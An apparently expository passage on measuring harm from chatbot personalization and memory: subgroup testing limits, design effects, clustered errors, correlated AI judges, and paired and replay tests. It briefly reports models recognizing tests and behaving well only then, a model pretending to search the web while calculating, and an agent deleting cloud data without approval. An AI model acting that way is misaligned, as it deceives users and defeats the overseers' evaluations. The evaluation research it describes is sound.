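Every yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so *k* attributes create 2ᵏ groups. With 19 attributes there are 524,288 groups, which would average about 15,000 members each if all 8 billion people in the world took part.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked whether any test could distinguish a model that improves accuracy by at least one percentage point for every group from one that makes some group worse off. They found that with 19 or more attributes, every possible test does no better than chance in the worst case. With 50,000 people, which is more typical of a medical dataset, the limit is three attributes.

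Testing is difficult because the tester doesn't know which group to suspect. Suppose personalization makes one of the 524,288 groups worse off by one percentage point and changes no other group's average. In the worst case for the tester, it also changes every individual outcome, with improvements and losses nearly cancelling out. Chance alone would then make more than 50,000 unharmed groups appear at least one percentage point worse off.

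The probability of error here is the average of the false alarm rate and the rate of missed benefits. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula puts it at 13% with 18 attributes and 97% with 19. The best possible test can't have a 97% error rate, because a coin toss is wrong only half the time. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) derived a tighter formula that never exceeds 50%. It lowers the limit on the number of attributes, since the minimum error for 8 billion people rises from about 6% with 16 attributes to 49% with 17.

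A chatbot's memory can easily hold that much information. The 80 ChatGPT users in Zannettou's study had an average of 26 memory entries each. Not every entry is a separate yes-or-no attribute, but nobody could test every combination of the stored information.

Cornelis and colleagues also calculated how many people each group needs. To keep the error from necessarily exceeding *v* when the smallest gain of interest is *ε*, every group must have at least

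*m* = ln(1 + 4 × 2ᵏ × (1 − 2*v*)²) / ln(1 + *ε*²)

members, if all groups are the same size. For three attributes, a gain of 0.01 (one percentage point) and an error of 25%, this is

ln(1 + 4 × 8 × 0.25) / ln(1.0001) = ln 9 / ln 1.0001 ≈ 22,000.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Groups | Minimum people per group | Minimum people in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11,000 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 22,000 | 176,000 |
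| 10 | 1,024 | 69,000 | 71 million |
| 16 | 65,536 | 111,000 | 7.3 billion |
| 17 | 131,072 | 118,000 | 15.4 billion |

With fewer people than this, every test's error exceeds 25% in its worst case, and even 25% is a lax standard. Having enough people doesn't guarantee that a reliable test exists.

Real groups also differ in size, so a random sample must be larger to include enough users from the small ones. If three independent attributes each apply to 10% of users, only 0.1% of users have all three. A random sample would need about 22 million users to include 22,000 of them.

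### When the limits are less severe

These results assume that the tester knows nothing about how personalization changes people's outcomes and wants to confirm a benefit for every group at once. A test may need far fewer people if the tester already knows something about those changes or doesn't need to confirm a benefit for every group at once.

Larger effects are much easier to detect. The minimum group size is roughly proportional to 1/*ε*², so a gain of five percentage points with three attributes requires about 880 people per group instead of 22,000.

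Testing fewer groups mainly reduces the total number of users needed. Going from ten attributes to three lowers the minimum per group by about two thirds and the total from 71 million people to 176,000. A developer could therefore choose a few groups in advance, such as users whose memories mention an eating disorder, and leave other combinations untested.

Knowing that harm is rare reduces the number of users needed even more. The worst-case formula assumes personalization could change every person's outcome, but when harm is rare, most users get a harmless answer either way. Suppose personalization lowers the harm rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the harmful answers before and after almost never go to the same users. The outcome then changes for only about 0.3% of users. For three attributes, the worst-case formula requires 2.2 million people per group. Cornelis and colleagues' general result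 replaces ln(1 + *ε*²) with ln(1 + *ε*²/0.003) in this case, which lowers the minimum to about 6,600.

A graded score can also reduce the number of people a test needs. If individual gains follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, a test for an average gain of 0.01 with three attributes requires at least 220 people per group. With 8 billion people, testing then becomes impossible at 23 attributes instead of 17, or at 26 if individual gains cluster more tightly around the average. This advantage shrinks or disappears if a judge's scores vary widely from person to person.

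Cornelis and colleagues compared both kinds of measure on about 13,000 intensive care patients, divided into four groups by age and race. One model predicted whether a patient would stay more than three days. Adding age and race lowered its overall error by 0.26 percentage points but raised its error for younger non-white patients by 2.2 points. Any test for a gain of at least 0.2 points in every group would have a worst-case error above 40%. For another model, which predicted the length of stay, the same lower bound was below 5%, so the data didn't rule out a reliable test. The evidence of a benefit is weak, though, because the smallest gain of any group was 0.0021, barely above the threshold of 0.002.

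Monteiro Paes and colleagues also used partly simulated data to check their bounds on the error in estimating the benefit. The actual errors were close to the theoretical minimum and sometimes below it, which suggests that real data can be somewhat easier than the worst case, though perhaps not by much.

A developer with ten attributes could test them one at a time, which means testing 20 overlapping groups instead of 1,024 separate ones. But this could miss some regressions, as an invented example from Suriyakumar and colleagues shows.

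| Group | People | Errors without personalization | Errors with personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Errors fall from 25 to 24 among women and among young people, and from 25 to 0 among men and among older people. A tester who checked age and sex separately would find fewer errors in every group, even though the personalized model is wrong about every young woman.

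## Correcting for harms that are not independent

The calculations so far used one conversation per user. Real tests often use more, because a team that has recruited or invented 5,000 users will want more than 5,000 conversations. If the team treats conversations with the same user as independent, it will overstate its certainty.

### Why harms come in clusters

A user's conversations share one user state, so a single fault in it can affect many of them. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers put errors into an AI agent's memory and followed them to the end of a dialogue. Distorting a record raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points over a control edit, and 80% of the distorted records were still in memory at the end. The test used only one model and 20 scenes. True memories can also put the same person at risk repeatedly. Guo and colleagues found that the loss of safety on privacy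 requests depended partly on whether the memory contained explicit identifying details.

Memories also build on earlier answers, so one harm can make the next more likely. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, traced this in 144 constructed dialogues with two small models. They replaced one of the model's answers with either a correct or an incorrect version that differed in a single claim. The error could then spread through the memory, the user's next question, or both. Errors that entered through memory lasted longer. Their influence generally faded as the dialogue went on, but an error sometimes remained in memory after disappearing from the model's ordinary answers.

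A faulty memory can also produce new faulty ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) explains that an agent may copy a faulty record when it carries out a task and then store the result as a new record. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls this "error reproduction". Deleting the original record would not remove its copies.

Harm can become more common even if every memory is accurate. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved copies of office assistants' memories after different numbers of routine tasks, then gave the assistants the same harmless requests with each copy. As the memories grew, the assistants more often leaked private information or made other unsafe statements that they did not make without memory. If chatbots behave the same way, a test on new accounts will underestimate the harm to long-time users.

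Harms to different users are also linked, because the users share a model. If an update stops the summarizing step from recording eating disorders, every user with that history loses the same protection at once, and reports of harm may arrive in a burst.

Some dependence comes from the test itself. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable link between a model's errors on different questions when each answer was drawn independently. Links appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Testers can avoid the links caused by a shared seed by using a new seed for each answer.

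### The design effect

Let *θ* be the harm rate per conversation, *m* the number of conversations per user, and *ρ* the intra-user correlation, which measures how much more alike one user's outcomes are than those of different users. The outcome of one conversation, counted as 1 if harmful and 0 if not, has variance *θ*(1 − *θ*). The number of harmful conversations for one user has a larger variance, because each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of conversations adds a covariance of *ρθ*(1 − *θ*):

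*mθ*(1 − *θ*) + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρθ*(1 − *θ*) = *mθ*(1 − *θ*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

The part before the brackets is the variance for independent conversations. The part in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates the variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) traces the design effect to survey research, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. If *ρ* is 0, the design effect is 1 and the variance is unchanged. If *ρ* is 1, the design effect is *m*, and all of a user's conversations count as one.

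Suppose a team judges 100,000 conversations from 5,000 users, 20 each, and *ρ* is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the effective sample size is 100,000 / 6.7, or about 14,900. If the team finds no harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the harm rate of about 0.02% instead of 0.003%. The table shows how the bound changes if the team spreads the same 100,000 conversations over more or fewer users.

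| Users | Conversations each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound after no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 20,000 | 5 | 2.2 | 45,500 | 0.007% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 6.7 | 14,900 | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 30.7 | 3,300 | 0.09% |

Conversations from one user count for at most 1/*ρ* independent conversations, which is 3.3 here, however many the team collects. Twenty conversations from one user already count for 3.0, so a team with a fixed budget should recruit more users before it collects more conversations from each.

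For rare harms, *ρ* has a simple meaning. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, studies how dependence affects estimates of how often a score passes a threshold. The same algebra applies to harm. If one of a user's conversations is harmful, the probability that another one is harmful too is

*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*ρ*,

which is close to *ρ* when *θ* is small. A value of 0.3 therefore means that a user who has had one harmful conversation has about a 30% chance of harm in any other. That is a pessimistic assumption for many harms. In the earlier example, where 1% of users had a harm rate of 5% and everyone else 0.1%, *ρ* is only 0.016 and the design effect for 20 conversations is 1.3. A distorted memory that comes up in most of a user's conversations could produce a much higher value.

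Because the correlation *ρ* depends on what a tester counts as harm, the same conversations can have several effective sample sizes. Noonan found that 1,000 rows of text from a set of documents gave as much information as about 217 independent rows for estimating a score's median, but about 621 for estimating its 95th percentile. A team that measures both mild flattery and dangerous medical advice needs a separate *ρ* for each.

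Borrowing *ρ* from elsewhere is risky. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance*, a study of severe complications in pregnancy, reports that estimates for rare outcomes are unreliable and that the correlation tends to rise as an outcome becomes more common. The design effect should also be calculated from correlations between the outcomes themselves. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* reports that for clinical events in people with diabetes, these were much smaller than correlations from a logistic model (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes).

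The formula also assumes that every user has the same number of conversations. Anglin considers the average number a reasonable substitute, but it can be badly wrong when a few people use a product far more than the rest. Noonan replaces *m* with the sum of the squared numbers of conversations divided by their total. Suppose 4,500 users have 10 conversations each and 500 have 110 each. The average is still 20, but the corrected *m* is

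(4,500 × 10² + 500 × 110²) / 100,000 = 65.

With *ρ* at 0.3, the design effect rises from 6.7 to 20.2, and the effective sample size falls to about 5,000. This correction assumes that heavy users have the same harm rate as everyone else, which is doubtful if growing memory makes answers less safe. Sampling the same number of conversations from each user avoids the unequal weights, but the team should still report heavy users separately.

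### Clustered standard errors

A team that has found some harm doesn't need to estimate *ρ* first. It can calculate a clustered standard error, which measures the dependence directly from the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for tests that ask several questions about the same passage of text. For users with several conversations, the formula amounts to

SE = (1/*n*) × √( sum over users of (*h*ᵤ − *m*ᵤ*p*)² ),

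where *n* is the total number of conversations, *p* is the overall harm rate, and user *u* has *m*ᵤ conversations, of which *h*ᵤ are harmful. Each user contributes one number to the sum, namely how many more or fewer harmful conversations they had than the average would predict.

Suppose the team finds 100 harmful conversations among the 100,000, a rate of 0.1%. If it treats the conversations as independent, the standard error is 0.01 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 0.08% to 0.12%. If the 100 conversations come from 100 different users, the clustered standard error is almost the same. But if they come from 10 users with 10 each, the clustered standard error is 0.032 percentage points and the interval runs from about 0.04% to 0.16%.

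The design effect gives the same answer. For each harmful conversation in the second case, 9 of that user's other 19 were also harmful, so *ρ* is about 9/19, or 0.47, and the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.47, or about 10. Multiplying the variance by 10 makes the standard error about 3.2 times as large. Miller found that the clustered standard error on a real reading test was about three times as large as the ordinary one.

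To compare personalized answers with the baseline, the team analyzes the difference between the two outcomes for each conversation and still groups by user. A live experiment should also assign each user, rather than each conversation, to one version.

### When harm is too rare for the formula

If the team finds no harm, the clustered standard error is zero, which would wrongly imply that the team knows the harm rate exactly. The design effect still gives a bound on the rate, but the bound is approximate because it depends on the probability of finding no harm, and the design effect describes only the variance. That probability can differ between two products with the same harm rate and the same *ρ*.

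One approach is to model how harm varies between users. A beta-binomial model gives each user their own harm rate, drawn from a flexible curve called a beta distribution. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, use such a model for repeated ratings by one judge. With *s* = (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*, the probability that a user has no harmful conversation in *m* is the product, for *j* from 0 to *m* − 1, of

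((1 − *θ*)*s* + *j*) / (*s* + *j*).

When *ρ* is 0.3, setting the probability that none of the 5,000 users has a harmful conversation to 5% gives an upper bound of 0.010%, half the bound from the design effect.

The beta-binomial bound is lower because the model includes many users with moderately low harm rates, and a test would probably have caught some of them. The bound is higher if most users have no risk and a few have a harm rate of 30%. The value of *ρ* is still about 0.3, but the harm is confined to fewer people. Twenty conversations per user would almost certainly expose any such user in the sample, so the team can conclude that they make up at most 3/5,000, or 0.06%, of users. The harm rate over all conversations is then at most 0.3 × 0.06% = 0.018%, which is about the highest bound that any pattern with this *ρ* can give.

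The team can also avoid *ρ* by counting users instead of conversations. If none of the 5,000 users had a harmful conversation in 20, then with 95% confidence at most 0.06% of all users would have at least one in 20 conversations. The harm rate per conversation can't be higher than that share, so 0.06% is a valid bound for it too.

| Assumption | Upper bound on harmful conversations after no harm in 100,000 |
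|---|---|
| Conversations are independent | 0.003% |
| *ρ* = 0.3, beta-binomial model | 0.010% |
| *ρ* = 0.3, harm confined to users with a 30% harm rate | 0.018% |
| *ρ* = 0.3, design effect | 0.020% |
| *ρ* unknown, counting users | 0.06% |

With no harmful conversations in the sample, the data can't show which pattern is right. The user-level bound is the safest choice, and the beta-binomial bound makes sense only if earlier tests support the beta-binomial model.

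If the team finds harm in at least a few dozen users, it can resample whole users instead. It draws 5,000 users at random from its sample, allowing repeats, keeps all of each user's conversations, and recalculates the harm rate. After repeating this a few thousand times, it takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This method, the cluster bootstrap, also works for measures that have no formula for their standard error.

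With few users, the intervals can be too narrow. In Anglin's simulations of 20 people with about 30 texts each, a version of the cluster bootstrap produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 91.7% of the time. Resampling each person's texts as well raised this to 94.7%. Those simulations measured a common outcome, which occurred in about 90% of texts. For a rare harm, the number of affected users matters more than the number of users tested, and resampling can't help if no one in the sample was affected.

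### Judges that repeat their mistakes

Adding judges, or asking one judge several times, can also give a false sense of certainty. A judge that misinterprets an answer once will probably do so again. Zhang and Martinez had seven open models rate each of 250 answers ten times, under three sets of instructions. On the more balanced of their two datasets, the ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

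Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the design effect formula makes the nine judges worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges.

All nine panel members were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was less accurate than its best member on two of the three datasets and at most 0.2 percentage points more accurate on the third.

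*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested stronger judges and included safety data. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but their errors on 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset had a correlation of 0.60, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, while a single one of them averaged 71%. Adding five small open models, which were less accurate but made different mistakes, and three Gemini models raised the effective number of judges to 3.1 and the majority's accuracy to 71%.

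Counting votes as separate observations can make a regression appear where there is none. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, but a test that treated each pair of answers as a single observation did not. A safety team should therefore combine the votes on each conversation first and then group the conversations by user.

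Grouping by user also accounts for some of the judge's errors. If the judge misreads a note about one woman and flags all 20 of her conversations, the clustered standard error will reflect that repeated mistake. But if it overlooks the same kind of harm for every user, the results will look consistent and the standard error won't reveal the problem. This risk is probably greatest when the judge and the chatbot are related, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture share more of their errors. Human reviewers need to check some of the answers the judge passed as well as those it flagged.

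### What more users cannot fix

Grouping by user assumes that one user's outcomes are independent of another's. A flaw in the shared model breaks that assumption, and the correlation it creates between users can matter far more than the correlation within users.

Suppose a product has 10 million users and an average of 1,000 of them suffer a certain harm after each update. If each user has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance, the standard deviation is

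√(10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 32,

so almost every update will harm between 900 and 1,100 people. Now suppose instead that each update has a 1% chance of introducing a flaw that harms 100,000 people of a certain type, and otherwise harms nobody. The average is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is

100,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 9,950.

In this second case, 99 updates in 100 would look perfectly safe. The correlation between any two users' outcomes is only about 0.01, but with 10 million users the design effect is about 99,000. All 10 million users of one update therefore provide only as much information about the average harm from updates as about 100 independent users would, and a billion users would provide no more.

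Testing more users helps establish whether the current version has the flaw, but it provides little evidence about the next version. For that, the team needs results from many versions, which accumulate slowly. After 20 versions without a flaw, the chance that a given version has one could still be as high as 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 versions without a flaw, or more than eleven years at one version every two weeks. Successive versions also share much of their training, so they aren't fully independent either.

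The same reasoning applies to types of user. PS-Bench, Guo and colleagues' benchmark, produces 7,500 answers for each combination of model and memory system, but from only ten user states. If a flaw affects 1% of user states, ten chosen at random have less than a 10% chance of including an affected state, and adding requests would not raise that chance.

Results from a single period can also mislead. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on one Enron employee's mailbox from January 2000 to August 2001, as the company approached collapse. Violations accumulated when the assistant had memory, but they also accumulated when it didn't, because the volume of email grew and its topics became more sensitive. A team that tested only the assistant with memory could have attributed the effect of these changes to memory.

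A less obvious common cause is the model's reaction to being tested. Kaur points out that if a model recognizes a test and adopts one strategy throughout, that strategy limits what all the trials together can reveal. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of noticing the test and behaving well throughout, a clean result can reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by at most a factor of 20, even after a million trials. Varying the requests won't help if the model recognizes them all as tests.

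### Repeated failures are easier to reproduce

Dependence also makes harms easier to reproduce and diagnose. If harm occurred at random in 0.1% of conversations, a developer who reran a reported conversation ten times would have about a 1% chance of seeing it again. If the user's state makes 30% of such conversations harmful, the chance is 97%. The developer can then remove one memory at a time to find the cause, and test the same request on other users with similar memories.

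Rerunning a known failure also makes it easier to check a repair. If the repair had done nothing, the chance of ten harmless reruns in a row would be less than 3%. Without a known failure, the developer would need thousands of conversations to detect the same improvement.

A failure that a developer can reproduce is stronger evidence about whether a model can cause a harm than a clean test is. Kaur notes that if a procedure would produce a false finding only 1% of the time, a reproduced failure raises the odds that the model can cause the harm by a factor of 100. A clean result hardly lowers those odds, because a model capable of a very rare harm will usually pass.

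Finding the cause can still be difficult. In the *MemDoctor* tests, without feedback, a model asked to diagnose distorted memories found nothing wrong in two thirds of cases. Removing the bad memory may also not be enough, because a user who already believes the wrong answer may reintroduce it. Xiao and colleagues found that repairing the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, while repairing both the memory and the user's follow-up questions removed 98.3%.

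### The same people failed by several systems

Someone who gets bad answers from one product can switch to another, which helps only if the second product doesn't fail in the same way. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined this with commercial systems from 2020 to 2022 that recognized speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken digits, the systems of Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on

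0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 ≈ 2.7%

of the recordings. They all failed on 12.9%, almost five times as many. The same pattern appeared in all eleven datasets. Some recordings may simply be harder to understand. Toups and colleagues deliberately did not correct for that, because a case that is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another.

Improvements to one system rarely extended to cases that both other systems got wrong. These cases made up 27% of the errors a system could have fixed, but only 10% of the improvement. When Amazon updated its sentiment system, it corrected 78 such cases and introduced 78 new ones. A chatbot developer could check for the same problem by testing whether a new version helps the users who had harmful conversations with the old one.

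Shared components are one likely reason that harms are not independent. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) trained models for different tasks, using either data about the same people or data about different people from the same population. Sharing the data generally made the models fail the same individuals more often, although the average error rates were nearly identical. Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects. In the image tests, models trained from scratch had the most failures in common, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

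These systems are much simpler than chatbots, and neither study involved personalization, but language models share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. A user whose circumstances cause one chatbot to make errors may therefore also get errors from its competitors, particularly if all the chatbots receive the same personal information.

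Comparing broad groups may not reveal a person whom models fail repeatedly. When Bommasani and colleagues compared racial groups in US census data, they saw little sign that the models failed the same groups together. The repeated failures were much clearer when they looked at individuals. A chatbot developer can look at individuals this way only if its test records show which conversations belong to the same user.

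## Testing before release with and without each user's history

Before release, a developer can look for these harms with a paired test, which gives the model each request both with and without a user's history. Some pairs of answers will differ by chance, but chance should not make harmful answers more common with the history than without it, or the reverse.

### Running a paired test

The test has five steps:

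1. Assemble user states, ideally by feeding conversations to the product's own memory system.
2. Choose the requests before seeing any answers. Include some that the model should refuse no matter who asks, and some whose best answer depends on the user.
3. Answer each request with and without the user state, keeping the model and its settings the same.
4. Have a judge score the answers without knowing which ones used the state.
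5. Compare the pairs in which only one answer is harmful.

The first step matters because memory systems store different information about the same user. *MemAudit* (2026) tested several systems with the same simulated user, who kept raising deadlines, written agreements and exact paperwork. A model could infer from A-Mem's notes that this person valued practical fairness, but it could not infer this from Mem0's notes. A tester who writes memories by hand may therefore test ones that the product would never store.

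For the third step, Abeliuk and colleagues recommend using identically worded requests, so that only the information about the user varies. The drawback is that this leaves out differences in how people with different backgrounds would phrase the same request.

Telling a judge which answer is which can badly bias its verdicts. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) told a judge model which of two answers had gone to a man and which to a woman. It called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after the researchers swapped the labels. Hiding the labels reduced the problem. In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), hiding which answer had used memory changed only 10 of 200 verdicts, five in each direction. Blind scoring takes little effort, so it is worth using anyway, although a judge can still tell which answer used memory if it mentions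 a personal detail such as the user's dog.

### An example with 2,000 pairs

Suppose a team tests 100 invented users with 20 requests each and gets these results.

| | Harmful without the history | Harmless without the history |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful with the history | 30 | 12 |
| Harmless with the history | 2 | 1,956 |

The harm rate is 1.6% without the history (32 answers) and 2.1% with it (42 answers). Only the 14 pairs that differ can show whether the history made answers worse. If it had no effect, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, is

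2 × (91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 212 / 16,384 ≈ 0.013.

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 12, 13 or 14 heads in 14 tosses. This is the exact McNemar test, and the result is its p-value. A p-value below 0.05 usually counts as significant.

If the team ignored the pairing and compared 42 harmful answers in 2,000 with 32 in another 2,000, the p-value would be about 0.24. That test treats the two sets of requests as unrelated, so it allows for the possibility that one set was riskier by chance.

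Pairing reduces the number of users needed only if the same requests tend to fail both with and without the history. In the earlier calculation, detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% took about 18,500 users in each group. If every request that fails without the history also fails with it, about 6,700 pairs are enough. If the failures are unrelated, the test still needs about 18,500 pairs.

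The p-value of 0.013 is also valid only if the 14 pairs are independent. Suppose the 12 harmful answers came from just two invented users, six each, and the other 2 came from two different users. The team should then toss one coin per user, instead of one per pair, to set the signs of the differences. The users' net differences are +6, +6, −1 and −1, which add up to 10. With random signs, the total is 10 or more whenever both sixes are positive, which happens a quarter of the time, and −10 or less equally often, so the p-value rises to 0.5.

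The team should still investigate those two users, because 12 of the 14 differing pairs would rarely fall on two people in a hundred by chance. But the test provides only weak evidence of how common such users are. With two affected users out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the share of affected users is 0.2% to 7%, and it applies only to users like the ones the team invented.

### Personal content or just more text

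Adding a user's history also makes the model's input longer, and the history often comes with an instruction to personalize. To separate these effects, the team can run each request under several conditions, each adding one element to the last.

| What the model receives with the request | What the added step measures |
|---|---|
| The usual instructions only | Baseline |
| An instruction to personalize, but no information about the user | The instruction |
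| The same instruction and irrelevant text as long as the user's memories | Extra text |
| The same instruction and another user's memories | Personal content of any kind |
| The same instruction and the user's own memories | This user's particular content |

Testing the profile alone and the retrieved memories alone then shows which part of the user state is responsible.

Kelley and Riedl ran controls like these on Qwen3-235B in their debate test. When users disagreed with the model, the judge chose the reply written with neutral text as more open to the user's position 50.0% of the time, as expected by chance. That figure rose to 83.5% for replies written with only demographic facts and 84.5% for those written with a full first-person profile. Extra text alone therefore had no visible effect, while a few facts about age or education had nearly as much effect as a full profile.

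Jain and colleagues got a different result for Llama 4 Scout, which became 15 points more sycophantic with unrelated conversations in its context. A developer can't assume that a control result from one model holds for another.

Using another user's memories as the control works best for requests that are harmful no matter who asks. If a marathon runner's memories replace those of the woman with a history of anorexia, the swap itself could produce a dangerous diet plan. The control would then look at least as harmful as her real user state, but for a different reason.

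### Invented users and real accounts

Invented users are cheap, raise few privacy problems and can have rare conditions. But a language model playing a user may contradict its profile or reveal the answer it is supposed to be seeking. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) checks for both problems and reports the simulated user's faithfulness separately from the assistant's score. Invented users can also be caricatures. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that personas written by language models contain far more racial markers and culturally coded language than those written by people.

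Wang and colleagues compared simulated users with real ones. They had 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users ask 13 set questions from their own accounts, and tried to reproduce the results by giving the models either a random conversation from WildChat (a public collection of real chats), a WildChat conversation similar to the question, or an invented profile with an occupation and five personal facts.

On nine requests for recommendations, the models gave more varied answers to real accounts than they did without user state or with either kind of WildChat history. Invented profiles came closest to matching real accounts, but tended to produce more variety. On one medical question, the answers given to real users included all four options. Among simulated users, this was true only of those with invented profiles, who got the correct answer more often than real users did.

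This is encouraging for invented profiles, but similar variety doesn't mean that the right people get the right answers. A set of profiles could match the overall spread of answers and still miss every user for whom the model is dangerous. The researchers also chose the four questions with right or wrong answers because the models already answered them inconsistently.

Studies that recruit real users can lose participants and collect flawed data. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, half dropped out, some because they didn't want to log in to a chatbot account. The researchers had already limited the survey to 13 questions because longer versions lost more people. Of the 50 links to participants' chats that they checked, 32 led to the right question. Of those, 27 showed a correctly copied answer from a fresh chat, and 4 contained earlier conversation that should not have been there.

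A safety test would be harder still, since few people would agree to paste hundreds of harmful requests into their own accounts. They could share a copy of their saved memories instead. Wang and colleagues offered ChatGPT users 40 cents for theirs. But people with the most sensitive memories may be the least willing to share them.

### Replaying real conversations

A company can also test a new model on conversations its users have already had. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next answer. A grader model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, the researchers applied the same grader to real traffic to check their predictions. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations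 from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.75, but some errors were much larger. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product. For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming no change, although it did better for most of the behaviours that changed substantially.

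Outsiders can do something similar by replaying public conversations. When Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the typical error rose to a factor of 2.44. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so some of the extra error may come from changes in how people use chatbots.

The study compared models, but a developer could adapt it to compare answers with and without user state by replaying each message both ways. The developer would need a copy of the user state from just before the message, because today's memory may already contain the outcome of the conversation. Removing identifying information is also a problem, since the details that identify someone may be the ones that change the answer. The replay can cover only one answer at a time because, as Eloundou and colleagues point out, the user might have written something different next if the chatbot's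 first answer had changed.

Replayed conversations have an advantage over invented ones because models are less likely to recognize them as tests. A detector built on GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar percentage of replayed ones. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company now uses replay as part of its safety review before releases.

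Replay is riskier with agents, because an agent that repeats an old task could send a real email. For coding agents, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of outside tools. When this model could consult the original record, a copy of the files, and past tool responses, a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Without those resources, the judge did so 11.6% of the time.

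In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 (a safety report published with the model), OpenAI describes using this method on its own staff's coding tasks. Replay indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI also monitored actual use inside the company and found an increase of similar size. An agent that handles someone's email and shopping depends on more outside systems, so it is probably harder to simulate.

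### Changing only the user's name

In an early large-scale paired test in 2024, Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI used 1.1 million prompts from ChatGPT subscribers and varied only the name the model had on record for the user. A judge model compared two answers to the same prompt and decided whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

Because answers vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. Suppose a model suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter it will be the reverse, so the net rate is zero. In the earlier example, the 2 is subtracted from the 12 for the same reason.

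The judge found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall. Rates were higher for some tasks, and exceeded 2% when the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers. The judge's ratings matched people's closely for gender but less well for race, so the findings on race are less reliable. A name is only a small part of a user state, and ChatGPT knew the user's name in only about 15% of chats at the time.

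OpenAI still ran a version of this test on GPT-5.6. It chose just over 600 prompts that were about ten times as likely to reveal bias as ordinary traffic, then divided the score by ten to estimate the bias in normal use. This estimate assumes that the ratio stays the same from model to model. If training removed the bias from responses to ordinary prompts but not from responses to the chosen ones, the published figure would be too high.

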